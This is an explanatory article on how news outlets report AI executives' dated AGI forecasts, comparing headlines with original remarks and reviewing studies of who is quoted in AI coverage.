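# News coverage of AI executives' AGI predictions and its influence on policy debate

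## What a dated AGI forecast is and how news can amplify one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). For years only a small circle of researchers used it. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people who talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s were seen as cranks, according to Musser's September 2026 Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Now the leaders of the largest AI companies use the term in interviews, often giving a year when they expect AGI, and news outlets report that year to the public and to legislators. A dated forecast is a public statement that a named AI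 capability will or may exist by a stated time.

The best-known forecasts come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Their dates range from the end of 2025 to the early 2030s, and most of their latest ones fall before 2030. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September 2026 that he personally believes the company has already reached AGI.

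### The parts of a forecast

A dated AGI forecast has an event, a date, a degree of confidence and a definition that lets anyone check later whether the event happened. Spoken remarks rarely supply all four. The examples below come from three sources. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and sceptic, put two of Musk's forecasts side by side in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* collected several executives' predictions in early 2025. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻) followed Hassabis's changing estimate through 2026 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

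| Speaker | Event | Date | Stated confidence | Definition supplied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | "My guess", "probably" | None | Marcus |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Models better than people at almost everything | Two or three years | "Relatively confident" | None | Axios |
| Musk, August 2026 | Superhuman performance at anything digital | End of 2027 | None; AI "will" do it | Excludes work that involves "shaping atoms" | Marcus |
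| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | None beyond "soon" | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 澎湃新闻 |

Musk himself dropped "my guess" and "probably" from his forecasts between 2024 and 2026. A headline without a hedge (a word or condition that limits a claim) distorts a forecast only if the speaker hedged. Hassabis was more precise in June 2026, when he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AGI was three to five years off, with an error of no more than a year. Some remarks that are treated as dated forecasts have no date. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", which is a claim about method, but Axios listed it among predictions of AGI's imminent arrival.

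OpenAI's 2018 charter has a fuller example than any of the remarks in the table, none of which includes a probability. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The company gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. That condition includes an event, a period and a probability, and the charter also defines the event.

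### One term, several events

In the same charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Hassabis uses the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. His Google DeepMind colleagues Burnell and coauthors proposed a way to measure this. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, learning, attention, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system unseen tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone, though the researchers would still want further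 scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

Suppose that in 2028 a company has a system that writes software, keeps accounts and drafts contracts better than the staff who now do those jobs, but cannot retain what it learned last week. It might well qualify as AGI under OpenAI's charter, but it would fail Google DeepMind's test on memory and learning. Conversely, a system slightly better than the median adult at all ten faculties in DeepMind's test could fall short of the charter, because jobs such as surgery and tax law require more skill than the median adult has. A forecast of "AGI in 2028" can therefore be true under one executive's definition and false under another's.

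On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Seven weeks later, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) joked that the neighbours' AGI had arrived last month and suggested that Hassabis's version belonged to a different timeline. Hassabis has proposed a demanding test for his version. An AI given only the scientific knowledge that people had before 1901 would have to work out by itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

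Other definitions give different answers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks current machines do not qualify because they need far more text and computing power than a truly intelligent system should. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no question with a score measured against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory their weakest area. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a definition that also required AGI to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors.

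The date in an AGI forecast can depend heavily on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that its researchers drafted largely with language models and then checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but for "full automation of labor" the median was 2116. Progress since then may make both dates look far too late, but the 69-year gap between them came from the difference in what the survey asked respondents to predict.

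Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three moments that are easily confused when a forecast gives only a year: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The distinction matters for policy. In war games in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

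### What executives know and what they stand to gain

Journalists have good reasons to report these forecasts. Executives see models before the public does, and they decide how much computing power goes into the next ones. Altman said in a July 2026 podcast interview that AGI was very close, according to 龙's summary for Chinese readers, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He added that he was perhaps too confident about the models OpenAI was about to release, which outsiders could not inspect. Sarma and colleagues also think the companies are best placed to track how far AI is already speeding up AI research, which they consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains.

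The recent record gives this inside view some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated progress. He judged that a reader who took an executive's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. This finding covers near-term progress and doesn't show whether Hassabis is right about 2029.

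But executives also gain when people believe them. Their companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and investors have more reason to invest if AGI is near. Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said AGI was coming "very, very soon" at the January 2025 press conference where he, Altman and President Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project. Predicting a near date may also help with recruitment, since ambitious researchers would presumably rather join the company that looks likely to build AGI first.

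AGI forecasts can also be used in lobbying. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that promises of AGI help to justify public spending and hold off regulation, citing the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. They do not measure this influence, but forecasts and policy arguments do appear together. In the interview where Hassabis shortened his estimate to two to three years, he also warned that legislating before people understand the technology would almost certainly produce bad rules, and that bad rules are worse than none.

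Axios pointed to another convenience of predicting AGI in "a few years", which is near enough to excite people and far enough away that most will have forgotten the promise when it falls due. None of this makes a forecast wrong, but it gives reporters a reason to look for an independent forecaster, meaning someone who publishes AI forecasts and does not work for an AI developer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. They warn that prediction markets do not fully solve this problem, because traders with a stake in AI can move prices when few people are betting.

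### What counts as amplification

Amplification is coverage that gives a claim wider reach, more certainty or more standing than the original statement had. To test for it, one needs the executive's exact words and the story, and then four comparisons:

- How many people met the claim through the coverage who would not have met it otherwise?
- Which of the speaker's hedges survive in the headline and the opening paragraphs?
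- Has one person's guess turned into a company's position, or into what "experts" think?
- Does the story include the speaker's definition, earlier dates and financial stake, and the view of someone outside the company?

Brockman's September 3 remarks to reporters are a good test case because several people recorded them. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, quoted him as thinking "it might be about this model" and added that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relayed more of the briefing, as reported by the technology site The New Stack. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual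 concept".

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, has none of those hedges, but it is hard to call false, since Brockman did say he believed it. Constantin also noted that the US government review Brockman cited was voluntary, which an executive had no reason to mention. Fried's headline keeps Brockman's exact words but attributes them to OpenAI, which gives a personal belief somewhat more authority than he claimed for it. By the test above, each headline amplifies the remark in one respect but not in others, so neither "hype" nor "accurate" fully describes either one.

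News coverage can extend a forecast's reach without distorting it. Hassabis gave his October forecast to The Wall Street Journal, and outlets in India and China soon repeated it. The headline in Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, fairly represents his estimate of "two to three years", as does the one at 澎湃新闻, although the summary line on a Chinese reprint of the latter shortened the estimate to "within two years". A reader who saw all of these would correctly understand Hassabis's view, but might also feel that several sources agreed on the date, when all the reports came from one interview with him. Accurate repetition therefore amplifies only a forecast's reach. To show distortion, a critic has to find a change in certainty, standing or context.

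Three ideas from the social sciences help explain what such coverage can do. Framing is the choice of what a story stresses and leaves out, which suggests to readers how to understand it. Amodei's forecast of two or three years could open a story about jobs or share prices. Axios put it in a story about an industry that keeps promising imminent breakthroughs. Readers would come away from each story with a different impression of what the same quotation means.

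Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues the public and politicians treat as important. It differs from persuasion because someone can find Musk's predicted date for AGI ridiculous and still think governments ought to discuss AGI, perhaps ahead of the harms AI already causes.

The sociology of expectations studies how predictions attract money and effort, sometimes enough to bring the predicted thing closer. Altman's account of OpenAI's early search for computing power is a good example. 龙 reports that nearly all the cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers Altman approached told him he was crazy. Altman compared the search to raising money for a start-up, where one or two acceptances are enough. Microsoft accepted first, and Oracle later became a major partner. An executive who can persuade suppliers that AGI is coming gets the chips to attempt it, so the forecast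 affects whether it comes true.

A forecast usually reaches a legislature in stages. An executive first makes a remark, as Altman did in August 2026 for Time's profile of OpenAI, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). An editor turns it into a headline, and a reporter decides who else to quote. When the predicted date arrives, as Musk's first one did at the end of 2025, newsrooms either revisit the forecast or ignore it. By then, legislators and their speechwriters may have cited the year in arguments about what the law should do. Politicians can also hear forecasts directly from executives. According to a New York Times report that Axios cites, Altman told Trump shortly before the January 2025 inauguration that the industry would deliver AGI during his term.

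## How an executive's remark becomes a headline

Many readers learn of an executive's forecast only from a headline, several steps removed from the conversation. The first report picks out the remark and may leave out the question that prompted it. A news agency may sell its own version, which can lose its final paragraphs. Editors elsewhere write new headlines, which can drop the hedges. Translators and aggregators work from those, and a translation can change the verb. When someone runs the story again months later, it can be unclear what date the forecast should be counted from.

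The three cases below show these losses: a forecast by Altman, a story by the news agency AFP and a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft. They are examples and do not show how often such losses occur.

### From the conversation to the first report

An executive's essay or blog post stays available, so anyone can compare the coverage with it. A podcast is harder to check, and the conversation itself can make a guess sound more certain. Pixel Envy's *‘CEO Said a Thing’ Journalism Props Up the Myth of Elon Musk* describes a three-hour podcast on which Musk predicted that space would be the cheapest place to put AI in "36 months or less", maybe 30. The host repeated the number as a question. Musk answered "less than 36 months", and the two talked for another ten minutes as though this would happen. News outlets then covered the prediction as a serious forecast.

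In January 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably" get developed during President Trump's term. Keegan (2025) reported the interview under the headline *Altman: Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time*, which dropped the "probably". However, the line directly beneath it included Altman's admission to moving the goalposts on what AGI means, which is arguably a more useful warning than the missing word.

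PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI’s New Model Passes AGI Threshold*, from the same month, has a worse mismatch. Altman had explained that OpenAI sorts progress into five levels because people disagree about which level counts as AGI, and he wanted something more specific than a yes or no. Later he mentioned the ARC-AGI challenge, a set of reasoning puzzles whose makers would count 85% as a pass. OpenAI's system had scored 87.5%. The headline presented a pass on one test with "AGI" in its name as passing a threshold for AGI itself, the kind of yes-or-no verdict Altman had tried to avoid.

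### Altman's end-of-year forecast in seven headlines

Time published Heath's profile of OpenAI on August 26, 2026. Its headline, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, and subheading mention neither AGI nor a year, but the article includes Altman's forecast. The next morning, ZN.UA's *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* relayed the forecast in Ukrainian, reporting that Altman said OpenAI was not quite there, but that by the end of the year he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI.

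That sentence is more limited than it may seem. It states an expectation about an internal system, which outsiders might have no way to test, and Altman himself would be judging whether it was AGI.

Other outlets put the date in their headlines. Japan's Ledge.ai ran *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), and Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, ran *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). The aggregator AInauten carried a Geeky Gadgets headline, *OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026*. Two Chinese sites also ran the date, 凤凰网 in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) and 钛媒体 in *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*. 凤凰网 took it from a two-hour interview with Altman released the same day as Time's profile.

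In the table, "opening" marks something that the headline lacks but the first lines or the summary supply.

| Outlet | Headline in English | Date | Hedge | Definition | Company's interest | Second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (Heath) | Inside OpenAI's Reboot | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ledge.ai | Altman expects to have an internal system that "can be called AGI" by year-end | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
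| ZN.UA | OpenAI a step from general AI: Altman forecasts a breakthrough by the end of 2026 | Yes | Opening | No | Opening | No |
| Latent Space | OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026 | Yes | Opening | No | No | No |
| Geeky Gadgets, via AInauten | OpenAI Plans to Release Astra AGI System by the End Of 2026 | Yes | Opening | No | No | No |
| 钛媒体 | OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year-end: the model that hides its thinking, and the fight over capital behind it | Yes | Opening | No | Yes | No |
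| 凤凰网 | Altman's last battle! In four months, he delivers AGI | Yes | No | No | Opening | No |

The Geeky Gadgets headline is the least accurate. It described an internal system as a product that OpenAI planned to release, and the summary treated Altman's expectation as the company's "confirmation" of a timeline. AInauten passed this on while the space for its own comment still read "Coming soon". The mistake is understandable, because Altman was demonstrating Astra, OpenAI's next model, when he remarked that it would be the first to invent something new and significant, which he called a characteristic of AGI.

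Latent Space and 钛媒体 reported Altman's expectation as something that OpenAI would do, or said it would do. Latent Space also wrote that Altman estimated OpenAI would "declare" AGI achieved internally by December. A company can have a system that its chief executive calls AGI without declaring AGI achieved, and a declaration would be a much bigger event for investors and governments.

凤凰网, which carried an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, used the verb 交付, which normally means handing goods to a customer, and replaced the end of the year with a four-month countdown. The same article drops a hedge even more clearly in its coverage of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had told investors that "for many tasks" one could say AGI had been achieved. The article quotes him in full, but a subheading a few paragraphs later describes him as shouting that AGI has been achieved,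 with no mention of tasks.

Yet some of the outlets whose headlines exaggerated the forecast also gave readers the best reasons to be wary of it. 凤凰网 said within its first few lines that Altman needed to talk up AGI before OpenAI's stock-market listing in 2027, because a profitable rival worth twice as much would already be trading by then. 钛媒体 mentioned the fight over capital in its headline. ZN.UA's summary line listed departing executives, cybersecurity problems and OpenAI's loss of the lead alongside the forecast. Ledge.ai's Japanese headline reported Altman's claim most accurately but included no such context, so readers would have learned more from the Chinese coverage about why he might be making it.

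The Japanese headline kept "internal" and "can be called", while both English rewrites dropped them, so translation did less damage than might be expected. Lack of space is a poor excuse, because "Altman expects in-house system he'd call AGI by year-end" has nine words and Geeky Gadgets' headline used twelve.

None of the seven articles defines AGI in its headline or opening. ZN.UA's article later gives the definition from OpenAI's charter. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was 80% of the way to that goal. But Altman's remark about invention implies a different standard, which a model could meet without being able to do most paid work.

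On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days", as Fried reported. The "release Astra" half of the Geeky Gadgets headline had come true almost four months early, and Brockman, as the previous section described, said he believed the AGI half had too. AInauten's *OpenAI hails ‘new era of artificial general intelligence’ with Astra model release* noted in its summary that Altman, who had made the forecast, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" only days before. The August headlines had lacked a second view of this kind.

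### One wire story under two headlines

A news agency sells the same text to many newsrooms, and each writes its own headline, picks a photograph and decides where to cut. In March 2025, AFP released a story headlined "Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI". Fortune ran the text (Barfield, 2025) under the headline *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’*.

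Both headlines lead with the disagreement, and neither gives a date. The story's first sentence contrasts the executives' "hype" with the view of many researchers that it is marketing spin. The next three paragraphs define AGI as "human-or-better intelligence", quote Amodei's view that it "could come as early as 2026" with both hedges intact, and point out that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. A reader who stopped there would have the date, the hedges, a definition, the executives' stake in the prediction and a second view, which is far more than any of the seven Altman headlines and openings provides.

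Even so, Fortune's headline and photo caption turned one of the quotations into a stronger claim. Altman had written in a blog post that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". The caption has him seeing AGI itself "coming into view", and the headline goes further by applying the phrase to superhuman AI. The article quotes his original sentence correctly in its third paragraph.

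The story also has its own framing, which works against the executives. It divides companies from researchers less neatly than either headline implies. The first sceptic it quotes is Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the companies building these systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous academics in the field, are presented as taking the dangers of powerful AI seriously. The story also cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. That result supports LeCun, who had said much the same about large language models. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's date, because the question was about a method, which a company can change.

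Editors short of space often cut wire stories from the end. The last person AFP quotes is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge. He suggests that industry and academia may disagree partly because people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies investing in them. He also argues that governments should plan for AGI even if the executives' dates are too early. An outlet that dropped the last third of the story would lose both points and leave a simpler account in which executives promote their products and critics debunk their claims.

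### Forecasts that run again

Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. Michael Davis, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), noticed that business and technology outlets were giving the forecast "another run" in May. He could see no reason for it.

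Davis calculated that 12 to 18 months from February was nine to 15 months from late May. Counted from February, Suleyman's forecast puts the change between February and August 2027. A reader who saw the rerun in May and took the forecast as new would expect it between May and November 2027. Readers can misdate any forecast given as a number of months unless each report repeats the date on which the speaker made it. Reporters can avoid this by converting the months into a calendar date.

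Davis's own summary also shows how easily a writer can overstate what an executive predicted. He wrote that Suleyman had given people 12 to 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs. But the words he quotes from Suleyman are about tasks, and Davis himself notes that Suleyman expected doctors to stay in work and spend more time caring for patients.

A prediction can become outdated even when it names a calendar year. In September 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that Altman had made "his boldest prediction yet". Altman had said he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models" able to do things that people cannot. In June 2026, Fortune ran nearly the same story again as *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The opening kept "boldest prediction yet" but put "possible" in front of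 it. It also changed the technology's "past three years of progress" to "past years of progress", which removed the only phrase in the opening that would have shown the text's age.

By then Altman was moving to earlier dates. In July he described AGI as very close, and in August he gave Time the end of the year as his date. The June rerun therefore made him look more cautious than he was. The second view in Fortune's headline also provided no outside check, because it came from Altman's "rival AI billionaires", who expected the change even sooner.

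### How much exaggeration starts at the source

In these cases, it is hard to tell from the headlines what journalists added and what the executive had already put there. The best-known measurements come from health reporting. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, all issued in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went further than the paper's, causal claims from studies that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals.

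| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| People from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of what looked like newspaper hype was therefore already in the universities' own announcements. Journalists did exaggerate on their own in a minority of stories (last column). The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the wording of a press release caused the wording of the news. Some findings may be easy for anyone to overstate, whether in a press release or a news story.

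In a follow-up study of 534 press releases from scientific journals, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats reduced news coverage. Caveats were also more likely to appear in the news when the press release contained them.

Part of this health research carries over to AGI forecasts. A researcher could code the hedges in transcripts of a few hundred executthe remarks by executives and count how many survive in the headlines. The health results suggest that coverage would follow its source closely, repeating an executive's "will" and at least sometimes keeping a "probably". The examples above fit only partly, since the January 2025 headline dropped Altman's "probably", while AFP kept Amodei's "could" and "as early as".

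Sumner's team judged whether a press release was exaggerated by comparing it with a peer-reviewed paper. That method does not carry over to a prediction such as "AGI by the end of the year", which has no such paper. The evidence, if there is any, is an unreleased model and the judgement of people who work on it. A study of AGI coverage could measure how far headlines depart from what Altman said, but checking how accurate he was would take years and an agreed definition of AGI. The finding that caveats do not reduce publicity may also not reassure executives, because a founder who is about to sell shares has more at stake in a headline than a university press officer does.

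### What readers already take "AI" to mean

Headlines about AGI also follow years of other stories about AI. For *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied British news from 2018, well before ChatGPT. They argue that outlets shape expectations of AI by choosing whom to quote and what to compare the technology with. Together, those choices create what they call a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of separate technologies that seems able to solve nearly any problem.

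News stories can make AI seem like one thing that is good at everything, even if each story is accurate. Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that AI can read scans, on Wednesday that it can beat champions at a board game, and on Friday that it will run the buses. These are three unrelated programs, but the reader sees all of them called AI. When an executive later gives a date for AGI, the reader already half expects it to arrive. The study is a critical discourse analysis, a close interpretive reading of texts. It identifies how the impression arises, but does not count how many stories create it or test whether readers form it.

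Jonas Kaiser, a communication scholar, made a related complaint after ChatGPT arrived. In *“AI” discourse as misinformation* he argues that journalists who write only "AI" fail to distinguish generative AI, which produces text or images and which people could already use, from AGI, which was still theoretical. Counts from the Media Cloud news database show that American outlets usually used the generic term between November 2020 and November 2023. He thinks readers then interpret it through decades of films, and companies define it to suit themselves. He notes that only 18% of Americans had used a tool like ChatGPT when over half were worried about AI. That gap is weak evidence for his argument, since people can reasonably worry about a technology they have never used.

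Kaiser recommended writing "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence", even though the terms are clumsy. The gap he described between a chatbot that gets numbers wrong and a machine as capable as a person has narrowed a great deal since 2023. The meaning of AGI "has slipped", in the words of Musser's article, so a reporter who follows Kaiser's advice today still has to add whose definition of AGI the speaker is using.

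### "CEO said a thing"

The technology writer Karl Bode calls stories that consist of an executive's remark and little else "CEO said a thing!" journalism. In a passage that Pixel Envy quotes, he says they involve no actual journalism. He names Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Mark Cuban as regular beneficiaries, and Musk as the greatest. He thinks a lazy press spent most of two decades building Musk's reputation as an engineering genius. Pixel Envy adds that such coverage suits both sides, since the remarks bring in readers and the companies can ignore requests for comment and still be covered.

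In the summer of 2026, Gary Marcus responded to Altman's podcast remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The word usually refers to a point at which machines surpass people and progress escapes human control. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus asks why the remark was news. Musk had made the same claim in January, and versions of it as far back as 2017, and Altman had written much the same a year before. Marcus also objects that nobody making the claim had defined the word. He considers several definitions, including the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea of a machine that designs ever better machines and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's merging of people with computers, and finds that none has been met. As far as he knows, he was the only person who had asked the executives what they meant.

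The criticism only partly applies to Fortune's report of the same remark. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, continued with an expert's objection that a recent security breach involving OpenAI's systems "doesn't prove it", so readers saw a second view before the first paragraph. The opening then defines the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, a looser standard than Good's, and reports that Altman says the moment has come. The reporter, not Altman, supplied that definition, which made a vague remark sound like a specific claim.

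Defenders of such coverage can reply that a leader's expectations are often important facts in themselves. Altman decides how OpenAI spends its money and when it sells shares. If he expects AGI by December, investors, employees and governments have reason to know, even if they think he is wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh told AFP that AGI "would be the biggest thing that would ever happen", and that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, people would put some time into planning for it. That reasoning would also justify covering a forecast with fairly low odds of coming true. Latent Space normally avoids AGI dates because they are "so ill defined and unaccountable", but it decided that ignoring this one would be worse.

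Marcus's advice not to take the executives seriously is also hard to reconcile with Todd's scoring of near-term forecasts, in which company leaders did well.

The reply justifies a story that Altman expects AGI by the end of the year, which will still be accurate in January whatever OpenAI has built. It does not justify the headline "OpenAI to reach AGI bar", which presents his expectation as a fact about the future. It also doesn't address Bode's main complaint that reporters stop once they have the quotation. If a reporter had asked Altman in August what the system would have to do, who outside OpenAI could check, and what he had predicted the year before, the answers would have fitted in a paragraph.

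## Who is quoted in AI coverage

Reporters need other sources to check an executive's forecast independently. Several research teams have studied which sources reporters use through content analysis, in which researchers systematically code a defined sample of texts and count their features. They usually measure source share, the proportion of people quoted or mentioned in a set of stories who belong to a given group, such as company staff or academics.

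People from industry are the largest group in most of these counts, and many of the academics who appear in the news also have company ties. But the teams counted different things in different years, so comparing their percentages can't show whether industry's share is growing. They also sampled AI news in general rather than stories about when AGI might arrive.

### People, quotations and articles

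A newspaper might publish ten articles about AI in a month and quote one chief executive 16 times across seven of them. It might also quote four academics once each, in separate articles.

| Unit | Chief executive | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| People quoted | 20% | 80% |
| Quotations | 80% | 20% |
| Articles that quote the group at least once | 70% | 40% |

Every figure is correct, but the academics' share depends on what is counted. They supply a fifth of the newspaper's quotations and make up four-fifths of its sources, so a critic could cite the first figure and the editor the second. The last row adds up to more than 100% because at least one article quotes both the executive and an academic. Counting mentions would give a different result, since a story can mention Musk six times without quoting him.

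If one researcher had counted people quoted in 2018 and another had counted articles in 2024, industry's share would appear to rise from 20% to 70% even if the newspaper's coverage had not changed.

Research institutes can confuse the share of sources with the share of articles when they publicise their own work. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined eight months of AI news in six mainstream British outlets for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, gives the result as 33% of unique sources from industry and 17% from academia. But the institute's original press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, describes 33% of *articles* as "based on industry sources". An article can have several sources, so the share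 of articles with at least one industry source could be far higher than a third.

### Counts from three countries

Three other teams studied North American newspapers. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (*Disappointment or hype?*, 2026) coded articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published shortly before ChatGPT appeared. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examines only The New York Times. Barakat did the study for the New Protagonist Network, which studies the technology industry's influence on AI reporting. The page for her full report (Barakat, *Selective Perspectives*) also gives the share of quoted people who came from civil society. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) describes ten years of Canadian newspaper coverage and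 interviews with the journalists who wrote it.

| Researchers | Sample | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | Industry 33%, academia 17% |
| Brennen and Nielsen | Same | Articles | Nearly 60% about industry products, announcements and initiatives; 12% referred to Musk |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Articles that cite the group at least once | Company 75%, experts outside companies 64%, government 17%, activists 4% |
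| Barakat | The New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | Commercial technology 67%, civil society 6% |
| Barakat | Same | People mentioned | Commercial technology 61%, civil society 3.5% |
| Dandurand and colleagues | Canadian newspapers, 2012 to 2021 | Mentions of a name | Yoshua Bengio nearly 500, in 344 articles; Stephen Hawking 71 |

The three-newspaper study gives the least one-sided picture. Nearly two-thirds of its 208 articles cited an expert who did not work for a company, but 52 cited only people invested in the AI product under discussion. The sample leans towards business news because The Wall Street Journal published 100 of the articles.

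Barakat's 67% is the most lopsided result and the hardest to assess. She does not say in her two summaries how many articles or people she coded, or whether she counted someone who appears in ten stories once or ten times. She found that Musk and Altman were among the people the newspaper covered most. If she counted them again in every story, a few busy weeks of company news could account for much of the 67%. She thinks her findings probably hold for mainstream news more broadly, but three months of one newspaper cannot establish that.

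Some of industry's share follows from what newsrooms choose to cover. The British articles about industry products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to brain preservation, and a reporter writing about a company's new phone will usually quote the company. Dated forecasts are an extreme case, because a story that Altman expects AGI by December has to include Altman. Nearly all such articles must therefore feature an executive, and it would be much more useful to know how many also quote someone with no stake in the forecast.

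The 52 articles that cited only invested people come closest to such a measure, but they are about AI products. Vicsek and colleagues found that the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" were almost absent from their sample, and usually appeared when someone was criticising the ideas as unrealistic. A count from 2021 and 2022 therefore can't show whom reporters quoted about AGI in 2026, when executives were predicting in major interviews when it would arrive.

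### What CARMA's 43% measures

CARMA, a media-measurement company based in Dubai, ran a much larger count. For *Hype, hope or harm?*, its analysts reviewed 12,000 articles that 500 leading outlets in 37 markets published during 2025. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) gives Altman 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, Jensen Huang 13% and Amodei 4%. It also reports that chief executives made up "43% of all top commentator groups".

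Chief executives featured in "more than one in ten articles" about AI, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, which reported on the same study. The 43% figure is not the share of AI articles that feature them.

*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a CARMA study, covered 6,006 articles from January to June 2026 and divided commentators into eight groups. Chief executives accounted for 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22% and academics 14%. NGOs and think tanks, online creators, journalists and unions made up the remaining 9%.

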